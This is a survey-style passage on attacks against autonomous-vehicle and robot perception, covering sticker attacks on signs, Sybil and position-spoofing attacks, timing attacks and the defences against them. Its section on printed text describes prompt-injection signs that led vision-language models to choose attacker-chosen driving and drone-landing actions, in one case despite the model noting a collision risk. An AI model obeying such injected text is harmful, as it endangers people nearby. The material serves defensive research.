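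### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small networks, one trained on 17 common American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. They had full access to both networks and designed separate stickers for each. They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. They took head-on photographs across the whole range but tried angles of 45 and 60 degrees only from the closest distance.

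The first network output "speed limit 45" at all 15 positions, and the second output "speed limit 80" at 12 of them. The researchers also drove towards the signs with a smartphone camera, starting about 75 metres away and going no faster than 32 km/h. They classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended wrong answer in 85 per cent of those frames for the first network and 88 per cent for the second.

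In these tests, a person cropped the sign out of each image by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the attack did not work on detectors, which search the whole image. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of the attack did work on them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial recognition system.

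### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including a later version of Eykholt's, and tuned each on two publicly available detectors. They put altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove the cars past them three times for each combination of car, sign and pattern.

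Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both on the same car model, hid the stop sign in every run. That is a success rate of about 7 per cent, compared with the average of 52 per cent that the original papers reported for networks the attacker had not seen. The result is reassuring about patterns copied from the literature. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who buys the same car and keeps adjusting the pattern until it works. The tests were also limited to cars moving at 8 km/h in bright sunlight.

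The rate may be low partly because the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still displayed the sign correctly. These systems store the sign with its location and delete it only after the car has passed, however long that takes.

This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds with probability p at each. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time, but a fake sign needs to work only once:

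P(hidden) = p^m

P(fake accepted) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign in 3 per cent of approaches and gets a fake one accepted in 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this type to measurements on academic detectors. Eykholt's method hid the stop sign in 57 per cent of frames on average, but the estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach was below 7 per cent. The strongest of the three methods hid the sign in 87 per cent of frames, and its estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach was 45 per cent.

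The formula treats the chances as independent, although the camera, the network and the sign stay the same throughout. A pattern that works at 30 metres is more likely to work at 25, so the true gap between hiding and faking is probably smaller. The formula also doesn't cover stickers that make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

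Sharing detected signs between cars would work like giving each car a larger memory. If the ego car accepts any sign that one collaborator has detected, an attacker will find it even harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one.

### Why other sensors help so little

A LiDAR detects a sign's plate but hardly detects the print on it, so it can expose a sign that is only a projection but not a real sign that has been altered. The sign's outline is of little use either. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about seven of them land across a 76-centimetre stop sign at 30 metres, which is hardly enough to distinguish an octagon from a circle. Radar does worse because its resolution is coarser.

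That leaves other cameras, which can't easily meet the previous section's condition that the two sources should fail independently. A sign faces one stream of traffic, and cars on the other arms of the junction see its edge or its back, so the cars that can read it all approach from nearly the same direction. At 40 metres, the viewing angle from a car one lane over differs by only about 5 degrees.

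### Checks on a single car

The simplest check compares successive frames from the same camera. It removes brief errors, such as a misreading caused by glare, but it can make a persistent attack succeed more often. If stickers mislead the network in 85 per cent of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong 97 per cent of the time. Voting helps only when the attack works in fewer than half of the frames. If it works in 30 per cent of them, a five-frame vote reduces the error rate to 16 per cent, again assuming independence.

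A car can get a **second field of view** from another camera with a different zoom. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) describes a system that combines a 50-degree camera for medium distances with a 25-degree camera for long ones. The system coarsens the colours in the images, smooths them, takes the output of the more confident camera and votes over five to seven frames. It lowered the attack success rate from 37.4 to 18.2 per cent, and from 42.1 to 26.4 per cent against an attacker who knew the defence. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the second camera contributed. The physical check covered 15 scenarios with rain, glare, dirt or partly covered signs, but none with adversarial stickers.

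Trusting the more confident camera is a doubtful rule for altered signs. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the second network, given a head-on view of the stickered sign from 3 metres, output "speed limit 80" with 98 per cent confidence. At the same distance but 15 degrees to the side, it correctly output "stop", with 75 per cent confidence. A system that had both views and followed this rule would have chosen "speed limit 80". Treating the disagreement as a warning would be safer.

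### A second car on the approach

A collaborating robot that views the sign from another angle can expose an alteration that works only from certain directions, but not reliably. The sticker tests give a rough idea of how often another angle would help. The second network misread the sign from all seven head-on positions but still recognised a stop sign from two of the four positions at 15 degrees. The first network, tested with a different set of stickers, misread the sign from every angle.

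Sharing readings between robots that run different software looks more promising. Wang and colleagues tested the same printed patterns on two of their cars that could recognise stop signs. The two patterns that always hid the sign from one car never hid it from the other, so if the cars had exchanged readings, the second would have contradicted the first every time. However, each car had only three runs with each pattern, and the researchers had not tuned the patterns to either car. An attacker could try to design a pattern that deceives both.

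The cars in these tests did not exchange information, and Joshi and colleagues compared two cameras on one car. None of these experiments field-tested several agents checking the same sign, so they support the idea only indirectly.

To compare readings, the cars need to send the sign's position and the direction of traffic it applies to as well as the word "stop", since a junction may have four signs within 20 metres of each other. As with the van behind the truck, each message should also state whether the car had a clear view of the spot.

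### Maps and the road authority

**A stored map** stays the same when someone alters a sign, so the ego car can detect a conflict if the map lists a stop sign where the camera detects a speed limit. The car can also use the map to detect missing or fake signs, provided its position estimate is accurate enough to look up the right entry. Position spoofing can defeat the check where two roads with different rules run side by side, such as a motorway and its exit.

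This check may still be rare among carmakers. Wang and colleagues examined the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and found only the camera mentioned as a source for 12 of them, though manuals can leave things out. *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (Sato, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a public map to detect attacks on lane detection. The same approach would probably produce more false alarms for signs, because signs change more often than the course of a road.

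Outdated map entries are the main source of those alarms. If 1 per cent of the signs on the map are out of date, the camera misreads 1 per cent of unaltered signs, and an attacker has altered one sign in 10,000, then for every 10,000 signs the car finds about 100 conflicts caused by the map, 100 caused by ordinary camera errors and one caused by an attack. These rates are invented, but attacks would be a tiny share of conflicts under most plausible rates. When a sign conflicts with the map, the car should therefore look for further evidence before reporting an attack.

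Temporary signs are even harder to check because the map may not list them. If a road crew puts up a 30 km/h sign where the map lists 50, a car that always follows the map will drive through the roadworks too fast. A car that always relies on its camera gets no protection from the map. A compromise is to let an unlisted sign add a restriction but never remove one. The car then obeys the 30 km/h sign, and it still treats a mapped stop sign as a stop sign if someone puts stickers on it. However, anyone with a convincing fake sign can slow traffic down.

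**A message from the road authority** could solve the problem of stale maps, because the body that puts up the sign would also transmit what it means. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*, argue that roadside units sending this information directly could greatly reduce attacks on sign and traffic-light recognition, and might eliminate them, but they did not test the idea. The unit must transmit the authority's own record, because a unit that reads the sign with a camera can make the same mistake as the cars and then send it to all of them.

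Liu, Luo and colleagues also point out that a compromised unit can mislead many vehicles at once. In heavy radio traffic, safety messages may arrive several seconds apart. At 50 km/h, a car covers 42 metres in three seconds, so it would need to receive the sign's content well before the junction. A certificate (discussed in the next section) can show that the message came from the authority, but not that a clerk entered the new speed limit. Temporary signs again depend on somebody registering them on the day.

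### What the other traffic does

**Cross traffic** offers evidence that doesn't depend on reading the sign, because a printed pattern cannot change how human drivers who know the junction behave. If vehicles on the main road pass through the junction at 50 km/h without slowing down, they probably have priority, and the ego car should expect to give way however it classifies the sign. Cars ahead that stop at the line suggest the same.

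This evidence is missing when the road is empty, and it can be ambiguous. A car may stop because of a pedestrian, and at a junction where every arm has a stop sign, cross traffic stops too. Drivers also ignore signs, especially speed limits. If most of the surrounding cars are automated and use similar software, they may all misread the sign in the same way, and their behaviour is no longer an independent check. None of the sign experiments above measured how well this kind of inference works.

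### Printed text that a model follows

Some newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Unlike a sign recogniser, which chooses from a fixed list of signs, the model can interpret any writing in view and may follow it as an instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness using signs with optimised wording and colours on two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. The first three rows of the table are for images not used to optimise the signs. The last two are for printed signs photographed by a small robot car with another robot directly in its path. The figures give the percentage of trials in which the model chose the action or answer the attacker wanted.

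| Task | GPT-4o, no added sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no added sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Choosing a roof for a drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

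InternVL often chose the wrong action even without an attack, so the driving sign raised its rate of wrong actions by only 18 percentage points. In a simulation of the full landing manoeuvre, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign declared the debris-covered roof safe, it went there in 92 per cent of flights.

The signs worked more reliably on GPT-4o in new images, and Burbano and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o reads text better. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in their examples, so people nearby may not understand the instruction meant for the car.

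Much stronger models have appeared since, and these results don't show how they would respond, but there is little reason to assume that the weakness has gone away. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that OpenAI has admitted that attacks of this general kind, in which a model mistakes outside text for an instruction, can probably never be ruled out completely. It also reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, succeeded at least once in over 30 per cent of test cases when attackers had ten attempts.

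A second agent running the same model would add little protection if it could see the same sign, because Burbano and colleagues optimised each sign to work across many views. If two cars using GPT-4o each independently followed a driving sign 82 per cent of the time, both would follow it in 67 per cent of cases and they would disagree in 30 per cent. They would probably disagree less often than that, because the same model viewing the same sign is likely to fail in the same cases. A second view is more useful when the attacker has optimised the sign for a single image. Landing signs made this way succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but only 48 per cent of the time on new ones.

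An agent that cannot see the sign can still report the pedestrians on the crossing, but its report would not necessarily change the car's decision. In the driving tests, the model had often recognised the danger already. In one case, GPT-4o noted both the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. A check outside the language model could use LiDAR or radar to block movement into an occupied space. It would protect the robot car from the collision because it doesn't depend on any text, but it could not determine whether a car at an empty junction has to stop.

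Removing all text from the images would also remove legitimate instructions, such as a sign held up by a worker directing traffic. Burbano and colleagues consider text filters and authentication workable only in tightly controlled settings. They argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction fits the robot's surroundings and task. A map or a message from the road authority could help by showing that no official sign belongs where the robot sees one.

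### Three cars and a map

Suppose three cars approach the junction on the same road. Car A detects a stop sign, car B detects a speed limit at the same place, and car C detects nothing. The map lists a stop sign. The conclusion depends on the rule for combining these reports.

| Rule | Conclusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each car trusts its own camera | A stops, B and C drive on | Nobody notices the conflict |
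| Majority of the three cars | None, since no two readings match | Needs a fallback |
| Majority on "is there a stop sign?" | Drive on, 2 to 1 | C may not have had a clear view |
| Most confident car | Drive on, if B reports 98% and A 75% | An attack can produce high confidence |
| Most votes, counting the map as one | Stop, with 2 votes against 1 and 1 | A stale entry plus one error can win |
| Map overrides the cameras | Stop | Ignores new and temporary signs |
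| Strictest report wins | Stop | One fake stop sign is enough |

A weighted rule compares how likely the three reports would be under each explanation. A car might, for example, identify a sign correctly 90 per cent of the time, miss it 8 per cent and mistake it for the other type 2 per cent. If the sign is a stop sign, the probability of the three reports is 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.08. If it is a speed limit, the probability is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.08, which is the same. The camera reports therefore favour neither sign, and the choice depends on the map.

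If 99 per cent of the signs on the map are correct, the probability of a stop sign is above 99 per cent. In an area with roadworks, where the map's entry might be right only half the time, the probability drops to about 65 per cent. (This assumes that the other half is split equally between a speed limit and no sign, and that a car falsely detects each type of sign 1 per cent of the time when there is none.) Leaving out car C raises the figure only to about 67 per cent, whereas car C decided the outcome under the 2-to-1 vote.

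The calculation is reliable only if the cars make independent errors. If B and C run the same network, one set of stickers may have caused both reports, so they should count for less than two separate observations. Even at 65 per cent, the ego car should prepare to stop, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than entering a main road without stopping.

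## Checking who sent a report, from where and when

The calculation for the three cars assumed that there were three cars, that each was where it claimed to be, and that they all described the sign at about the same time. An attacker who can fake any of this doesn't need to alter a sign or deceive a camera. The ego car should therefore check who sent a report, from where and when, before comparing its content with anything else.

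### What a certificate proves

Each agent holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the content of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to verify the signature but not to produce one. A certificate from an authority that the receiver trusts ties the public key to a permission to send this kind of message. Verification fails if someone changes a single digit of the van's position while the message is in transit, or if an outsider without a certificate invents a message.

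The signature covers whatever the sender put in the message, so if the second car's LiDAR registers a phantom van, the car signs a report of a phantom van. An attacker who controls the car's computer can sign any picture of the junction with a valid key. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023), a survey of security for groups of robots and vehicles, argues that an authenticated sender is not necessarily trustworthy. It proposes that trust in machines that act in the physical world should depend on behaviour as well as identity.

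The European standard for sharing perception data, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), requires signatures on direct messages between vehicles and roadside units. The receiver must check that the sender's certificate permits it to send these messages, and discard the message if it doesn't. In this edition, the field for detailed permissions contains only a version number, so it cannot limit a sender to a particular role. Checking whether the reported objects are plausible is optional.

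### What the message contains

An ETSI message gives the sender's position, a reference time and, for a car, the direction it faces. For each detected object, it gives at least a position and a measurement time. With each position or speed, the sender gives an error margin that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time.

The sender can also describe the areas its sensors cover. By default, it repeats this description once a second. The receiver can then draw lines from a sensor past the corners of each reported object to work out which areas were hidden. Unlike a plain object list, this lets the receiver tell an empty road from a hidden one.

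To protect privacy, the standard requires a car to change its identity from time to time so that nobody can follow it by its messages. After a change, the car renumbers all objects and reports them as newly detected. The ego car then has trouble linking the new identity to any record of past behaviour, which matters for the trust scores discussed later.

The standard's measures against radio congestion can also weaken cross-checking. ETSI notes that a receiver may be able to identify manipulated data if it has enough independent sources. But ETSI also suggests, in an annex, saving capacity by leaving out objects that other agents have recently reported. One suggested method lowers an object's priority each time the sender receives a message about it, which removes the duplicate reports that a cross-check needs. Another gives an object higher priority if the sender views it from a very different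 direction than the other agents do. The second method is better for detecting attacks because it keeps the most useful duplicates.

### American standards and deployment

In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) defines how vehicles and roadside units describe detected objects to each other. The communication profile *US: SAE Sensor Data Sharing* pairs it with IEEE 1609.2, which specifies the signatures and certificates. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) also classifies uses, from driver warnings to automated driving, by the type and accuracy of the shared data.

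Deployment lags far behind the standards. C-Roads' *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025) counts about 3,000 roadside units and 2.5 million vehicles equipped for connected traffic services. These totals cover all such services, and carmakers plan to add shared perception at a later stage. Europe has at least 250 million cars, so at most about 1 per cent are equipped. At that rate, if 20 other vehicles were near the junction, the chance that at least one was equipped would be 18 per cent. The chance of at least three, enough to outvote one dishonest agent, would be about 0.1 per cent.

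Work on shared perception itself is mostly at the testing stage. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) provides tests of whether different products can interpret each other's messages. Traffic Technology Today reports that the University of Michigan's Mcity test bed has broadcast the positions of pedestrians and cyclists in the SAE format. The industry association 5GAA, which exists to promote the technology, presents a deployment district in Atlanta as proof that connected vehicles can work on a large scale. However, Traffic Technology Today reports that Martina Ferrara Snider of ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, called current pilots fragmented and small-scale.

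### One transmitter, many agents

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as multiple agents. If three honest cars report an empty road and one attacker uses four identities to report a van, the false report wins a majority vote by 4 to 3.

Certificates make it harder to send reports under false identities, because each identity needs a valid certificate. But a car that changes its identity for privacy needs several certificates, and an attacker who controls the car may be able to use more than one at a time. Many groups of robots also have no certificate authority to issue them.

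The radio signal offers evidence that doesn't depend on certificates. A receiver with two antennas can estimate the direction of a transmitter from the slight difference in when the wave reaches each antenna. It measures this as a phase difference, the part of a wave cycle by which one signal lags the other:

phase difference = 360° × d × sin(θ) / λ

Here d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength, and θ is the angle between the transmitter and straight ahead. Car-to-car radio at 5.9 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, and antennas are often half a wavelength apart. Suppose one agent claims to be 30 degrees to the right and another 10 degrees to the left. Their signals should then have phase differences of 90 and −31 degrees. If both signals have a phase difference of 90 degrees, the second agent is not where it claims to be, and the two may share a transmitter.

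Reflections complicate the measurement because the same signal also arrives after bouncing off walls and other vehicles. They can also help, because two separate places are less likely to share the full pattern of arrival directions than a single angle.

Honest agents can also be in nearly the same direction from the receiver. Two cars in neighbouring lanes 50 metres away are about 4 degrees apart, and two cars in the same lane may be in exactly the same direction. The directions of honest cars separate as they overtake or turn, while identities that share a transmitter always stay together. The receiver may therefore need several seconds of signals to distinguish the two cases, which is a long time at a junction. Distance helps to separate cars in the same lane. Gil and colleagues cite robotics research that used arrival angles against Sybil attacks and distance estimates against impersonation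 more generally. An attacker can still defeat the check by using a separate transmitter for each identity, but has to place the transmitters where the false agents are supposed to be.

Harvard SEAS's *Do You Trust Me?* describes how Gil's group tested the idea on robots in its laboratory at Harvard. A team of blue robots tried to agree on something, such as a common heading for driving in a platoon, while red robots created false identities to disrupt them. Each blue robot analysed the incoming radio signals to find out whether messages from supposedly different agents came from the same physical source, and used the result to give each identity a trust score. Over time, the blue robots learned which identities were probably malicious, ignored them and carried on with their task.

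Identities matter because one robot can pull a group further off course by posing as several. Suppose four blue robots want to head north and one red robot sends a heading of 60 degrees. If all five average their headings, the group turns 12 degrees off course. If the red robot poses as six agents, the group turns 36 degrees. The blue robots couldn't have exposed the attack by checking the messages against their cameras, because a proposed heading, unlike a reported van, isn't true or false.

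Harvard SEAS describes the outcome only in words, without rates for missed attackers or wrongly ignored robots. The experiments therefore support the principle but do not show how well it would work among moving cars and buildings that reflect signals.

### When the position is false

An agent can send a false position because it is lying or because someone has spoofed its satellite receiver. In the second case, the agent is honest and its certificate is valid, so only checking the position itself can reveal the problem.

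Cars usually combine the satellite position with other sources, such as LiDAR readings that they match against a map. In a simple version, the car gives each source a weight according to its expected error:

combined position = w × satellite position + (1 − w) × LiDAR position

w = (LiDAR error)² / ((satellite error)² + (LiDAR error)²)

Suppose the expected error is 0.5 metres for the satellite position and 0.1 metres for the LiDAR position. The satellite position then has a weight of about 4 per cent, and a spoofed shift of 5 metres moves the combined position by only 0.2 metres. On a road with few landmarks, the expected LiDAR error may grow to 1 metre. The weight of the satellite position then rises to 80 per cent, and the same shift moves the combined position by 4 metres. The correct LiDAR position now looks like the outlier, and a filter meant to remove bad readings may discard it.

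FusionRipper, an attack published in 2020, exploited this kind of weakness in the positioning software of self-driving cars. When the other sources were uncertain, the spoofed satellite position dominated the combined estimate. In tests on recorded drives and in simulation, the error grew large enough to take a car off the road or into the oncoming lane. The result applies to the software of that time, but any system that weights sources by expected error faces some form of this problem.

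In cooperative perception, one car's false position can also harm other cars. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGPS, a 2024 attack, as disrupting the alignment of shared feature maps by falsifying position data. The feature maps can be correct, but the ego car puts them in the wrong place, so objects that two agents both detected no longer overlap. A defence that looks for tampering in the feature maps could easily blame an honest sender whose GPS receiver was spoofed.

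### Checking a claimed position

**Ranging** measures the distance between two agents by radio. The ego car sends a signal, the other agent answers, and the distance follows from the travel time:

distance = speed of light × (total time − reply time) / 2

A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The other agent reports its own reply time, which is how long it takes to answer, and the ego car can't check it. A dishonest agent can seem nearer by overstating this time and farther away by understating it. The ego car can prevent overstatement by requiring an almost immediate answer and subtracting nothing for the reply time. If the answer must also include a random number from the question, the agent can't send it early. The agent then can't seem nearer than it is, though it can still seem farther away by delaying its answer.

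A single distance measurement does not give direction. If the second car is 40 metres away and its claimed position is 5 metres too far along the line between the two cars, the measured and claimed distances differ by the full 5 metres, but if the error is 5 metres to the side, they differ by only 0.3 metres. A roadside unit on that side would detect nearly the whole error, so ranging works much better from several directions.

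**Mutual sighting** checks a car's claimed position against the ego car's own sensors. If the second car claims to be in a spot where the ego car's LiDAR shows empty road, the claim is false or one of the two positions is wrong. At 40 metres, a sideways shift of 5 metres changes the angle by 7 degrees, which a LiDAR can easily measure, so sighting complements ranging well. It needs a clear view, and in dense traffic the false position may coincide with another car.

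**Matching shared objects** works even when the two agents cannot see each other. If both detect the same parked cars or lamp posts, the ego car can look for the rotation R and shift t that best fit one set of positions onto the other. It minimises

Σ |p_k − (R q_k + t)|²

where p_k is the position of object k according to the ego car and q_k is its position according to the other agent. If the best fit needs a shift of 5 metres, the sender's position is probably off by that much, and the ego car can correct the report instead of discarding it.

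Two shared objects are enough for this calculation in principle, but they should be far apart. If the two agents' position estimates for each object differ by about 0.3 metres and the objects are 30 metres apart, the estimated heading is uncertain by about 0.8 degrees. With objects 5 metres apart, it is uncertain by almost 5 degrees, and a correction based on it could increase the error.

Matching the objects that both the sender and the ego car see confirms the sender's position, but not the rest of the report. An attacker can pass this test by reporting those objects correctly and inventing a van only where the ego car cannot see.

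All three methods compare agents with each other, so they cannot detect an error that shifts everyone equally. If both cars' positions are off by 5 metres in the same direction, their shared picture fits together but is in the wrong place on the map. A known landmark would reveal the error.

A group of robots can easily detect a crude spoofing device. If all the false signals come from one transmitter, the differences in their arrival times are the same wherever the receiver is, so every receiver that locks on to them computes the same position. Three drones flying 20 metres apart would all report being in one spot, but measuring the distances between them or checking one drone's camera would show that they are apart.

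**Drones** are in some ways easier to check than cars, because they often have a clear view of one another. But they move in three dimensions, so fixing their positions takes more measurements. Distances from three stations that are not in a straight line leave two possible points, one on each side of the plane through the stations. If the stations are on level ground, one point is underground, so the drone must be at the other.

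Checking a report's content may be useless against a drone that reports a false position. Harvard SEAS gives the example of a search-and-rescue team in which a hacked agent claims to be somewhere it isn't and leaves a gap in the surveillance. Its report of an empty field may not conflict with any other report, because no other agent is looking there. A station near the field could expose the false position by sending the drone a signal that it must answer immediately and timing the reply, because the drone cannot make itself seem nearer to the station than it is.

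A drone's tilt matters as well as its heading. If a drone 50 metres up points its camera 45 degrees downwards, an error of 1 degree in the tilt moves the observed spot on the ground by about 1.8 metres.

### Old data with a new timestamp

A correct observation becomes false if the receiver believes it is newer than it is. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues tested this with DEJAVU, an attack that delays one sensor's data inside a single car. The data are genuine but old, and their timestamps look current. Software that combines camera and LiDAR data then treats readings from two different moments as simultaneous.

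On recordings from the KITTI dataset, delaying the LiDAR data by one frame (roughly 100 milliseconds) lowered the average precision of the detector MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera data by as many as five frames had almost no effect, because MVXNet relies mainly on LiDAR.

The recording car's movement helps explain the collapse, because an old scan puts even parked cars in the wrong place. At 15 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds shifts them by 1.5 metres. For a car 4.5 metres long, this lowers the IoU to 0.5, which counts as a miss at the common threshold of 0.7. The detector may still have found most of the cars, but placed them too inaccurately for them to count as detections.

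BEVFusion, a newer detector tested on the nuScenes dataset, lost less accuracy. Its mAP fell from 68.4 to 57.6 when the camera was one frame late, to 48.6 when the LiDAR was, and to 24.8 when both were. Longer delays made hardly any difference. This is odd, because a scan five frames old should misplace moving objects far more than a scan one frame old. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain it, so the size of the losses on nuScenes is harder to interpret than on KITTI.

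Tracking depended on the camera instead. The measure was multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which falls with every missed object, false object and mix-up between two objects. For cars, MOTA dropped from 82.1 to 72.4 when the camera was one frame late and to 22.1 when it was three frames late. When both sensors were five frames late, it was still 80.9. Their data matched again, so comparing them would not have revealed that the car's information was half a second old.

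The researchers also ran the attack on Autoware in a driving simulator. In one case, the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test a physical car. The attacker also needs access to the car's internal network, which is much harder to get than a position beside the road.

DEJAVU does not involve messages between agents, but its effects could reach those messages. If the second car's LiDAR data are late, the car computes outdated boxes, labels them as current and signs them. The ETSI message includes a measurement time for each object, but the sender supplies it. A signature that covers the time stops outsiders from replaying an old message as new, because changing the timestamp would invalidate the signature. The signature doesn't help if the sender's own clock or sensor data are wrong. Many agents also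 set their clocks by satellite, so spoofing the satellite signal can falsify both the time and the position.

Shahriar and colleagues propose signed timestamps from secure hardware, sequence numbers that expose repeated frames, and checks of sensor data against the car's measured motion. They did not test these defences. To check another agent's report, the ego car can look at how the reported objects are displaced, because different faults displace them in different ways. The table assumes a van coming towards the sender at 15 metres per second.

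| Fault in the report | Parked cars | Moving van |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's position off by 2 m | All shifted 2 m the same way | Shifted by the same 2 m |
| Sender's heading off by 2° | Shifted 0.7 m at 20 m, 1.7 m at 50 m | Shifted according to its distance |
| Whole message 0.2 s old | Correct | 3 m behind its true position |
| Scan 0.2 s old, sender's position current, sender driving at 10 m/s | All shifted 2 m forwards | 5 m behind its true position |
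| Only the van is false | Correct | Wrong by any amount |

The ego car cannot tell an old scan from a false position using parked cars alone, because both shift everything the same way. To tell them apart, it needs a moving object that both agents can see.

### How small a lie can hide

Honest agents also send slightly wrong positions, headings and times, so the ego car has to tolerate some disagreement, which an attacker can exploit. At the junction, the second car looks along the main road at the van. If the van is 50 metres away, an error of 1 degree in the car's heading shifts the van's reported position 0.87 metres across the road. If the van is travelling at 15 metres per second, a timing error of 100 milliseconds shifts its reported position 1.5 metres along the road.

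Only the unknown part of a delay adds to the position error, because the ego car can calculate where the van is now if the message states the correct measurement time and the van's speed. The table compares a pair of agents with poor clocks and headings to a pair with good ones. The poor pair is assumed to have errors of 1 degree in heading, 100 milliseconds in time and 0.5 metres in the sender's position. The good pair is assumed to have errors of 0.2 degrees, 20 milliseconds and 0.1 metres. Both pairs also have an assumed error of 0.3 metres in the detector's box. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

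| Displacement of the van, metres | Poor clocks and headings | Good clocks and headings |
|---|---|---|
| Heading error, across the road | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Timing error, along the road | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Position error, each direction | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Box error, each direction | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined, across the road | 1.05 | 0.36 |
| Combined, along the road | 1.61 | 0.44 |

These are typical errors, so some honest reports will have larger ones. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ego car accepts errors up to twice the combined value, it wrongly flags about 9 per cent of honest reports. With two collaborators each sending ten messages a second, that is almost two false alarms a second. Raising the limit to three times the combined value reduces this to about one every nine seconds.

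At the wider limit, an attacker can shift the van's reported position for the poorly synchronised pair by 3.1 metres across the road, nearly the width of a lane, or 4.8 metres along it without triggering an alarm. The shift along the road makes the van seem to arrive a third of a second later than it will, which could change the decision about whether to turn in front of it. For the well-synchronised pair, the limits are 1.1 and 1.3 metres, and the attacker can delay the van's apparent arrival by less than a tenth of a second. Better clocks and headings therefore improve security about as much as they improve accuracy. A later section covers attacks that stay within such limits.

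If the ego car widens its tolerance whenever a sender claims to be uncertain, a dishonest sender can loosen the check by stating a large error margin. A fixed upper limit on stated margins prevents this, and the ego car can treat reports with larger margins as too vague to confirm anything.

These margins for honest error are far too small to hide an invented van on an empty road, or a real one left out of a report, as long as another agent can see the place.

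## Comparing maps of free and occupied space

An occupancy map marks the ground around a sensor as free, occupied or unknown, so it can show the ego car where another agent found the road empty. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) used such maps to build a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). They also designed the attacks it has to stop, in which one participating car adds a fake vehicle to what the ego car perceives or removes a real one.

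### What a dishonest car sends

The attacker controls one car with a valid identity and can change anything that car sends. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios for adding a vehicle and 300 for removing one, all based on OPV2V. Each scenario lasted ten frames and had three to five cooperating cars, with the target within 30 metres of the ego car. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

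| Fusion level | What the attacker changes | Adding a vehicle | Removing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Points in its point cloud | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Intermediate | Numbers in its feature map | 90.0 | 99.3 |
| Late | Boxes in its object list | 98.7 | 0.3 |

(An appendix to the paper gives 93.0 per cent instead of 99.3 for removal under intermediate fusion.) Adding a vehicle counted as a success if any box in the ego car's final picture overlapped the chosen place at all, and removing one counted if no box did. The false vehicles had an average IoU with the chosen place of 0.55 in early fusion and 0.46 in intermediate fusion, so many were only roughly where the attacker wanted them.

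Data from honest cars limits what the attacker can do. In early fusion, deleting a vehicle from the attacker's own point cloud worked only about 5 per cent of the time, because the other cars' point clouds still contained it. The version that worked added false points around the vehicle, so that the detector no longer recognised it. In intermediate fusion, a feature map computed from a forged point cloud added a vehicle in 36 per cent of scenarios and removed one in 4 per cent. To do better, the attacker had to know the detector's inner workings, which every participant knows if all the cars run the same network.

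The attacks also have to be fast. The cars scan ten times a second, and the attacker must send its message before it has the other cars' data for the same scan. Zhang and colleagues found that data from the previous scan was good enough for the attack. Preparing the attack on intermediate fusion took 89 milliseconds on average, just under the 100 milliseconds between scans.

An attack from 2021 was designed for an attacker who already had everyone's current data. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, each frame contained 56 false boxes on average, some of them off the road, but the attack succeeded at a chosen place in only 14 to 22 per cent of scenarios. CAD flagged every attacked frame. The newer attacks change one place and leave the rest of the picture almost intact, so they are much harder to notice.

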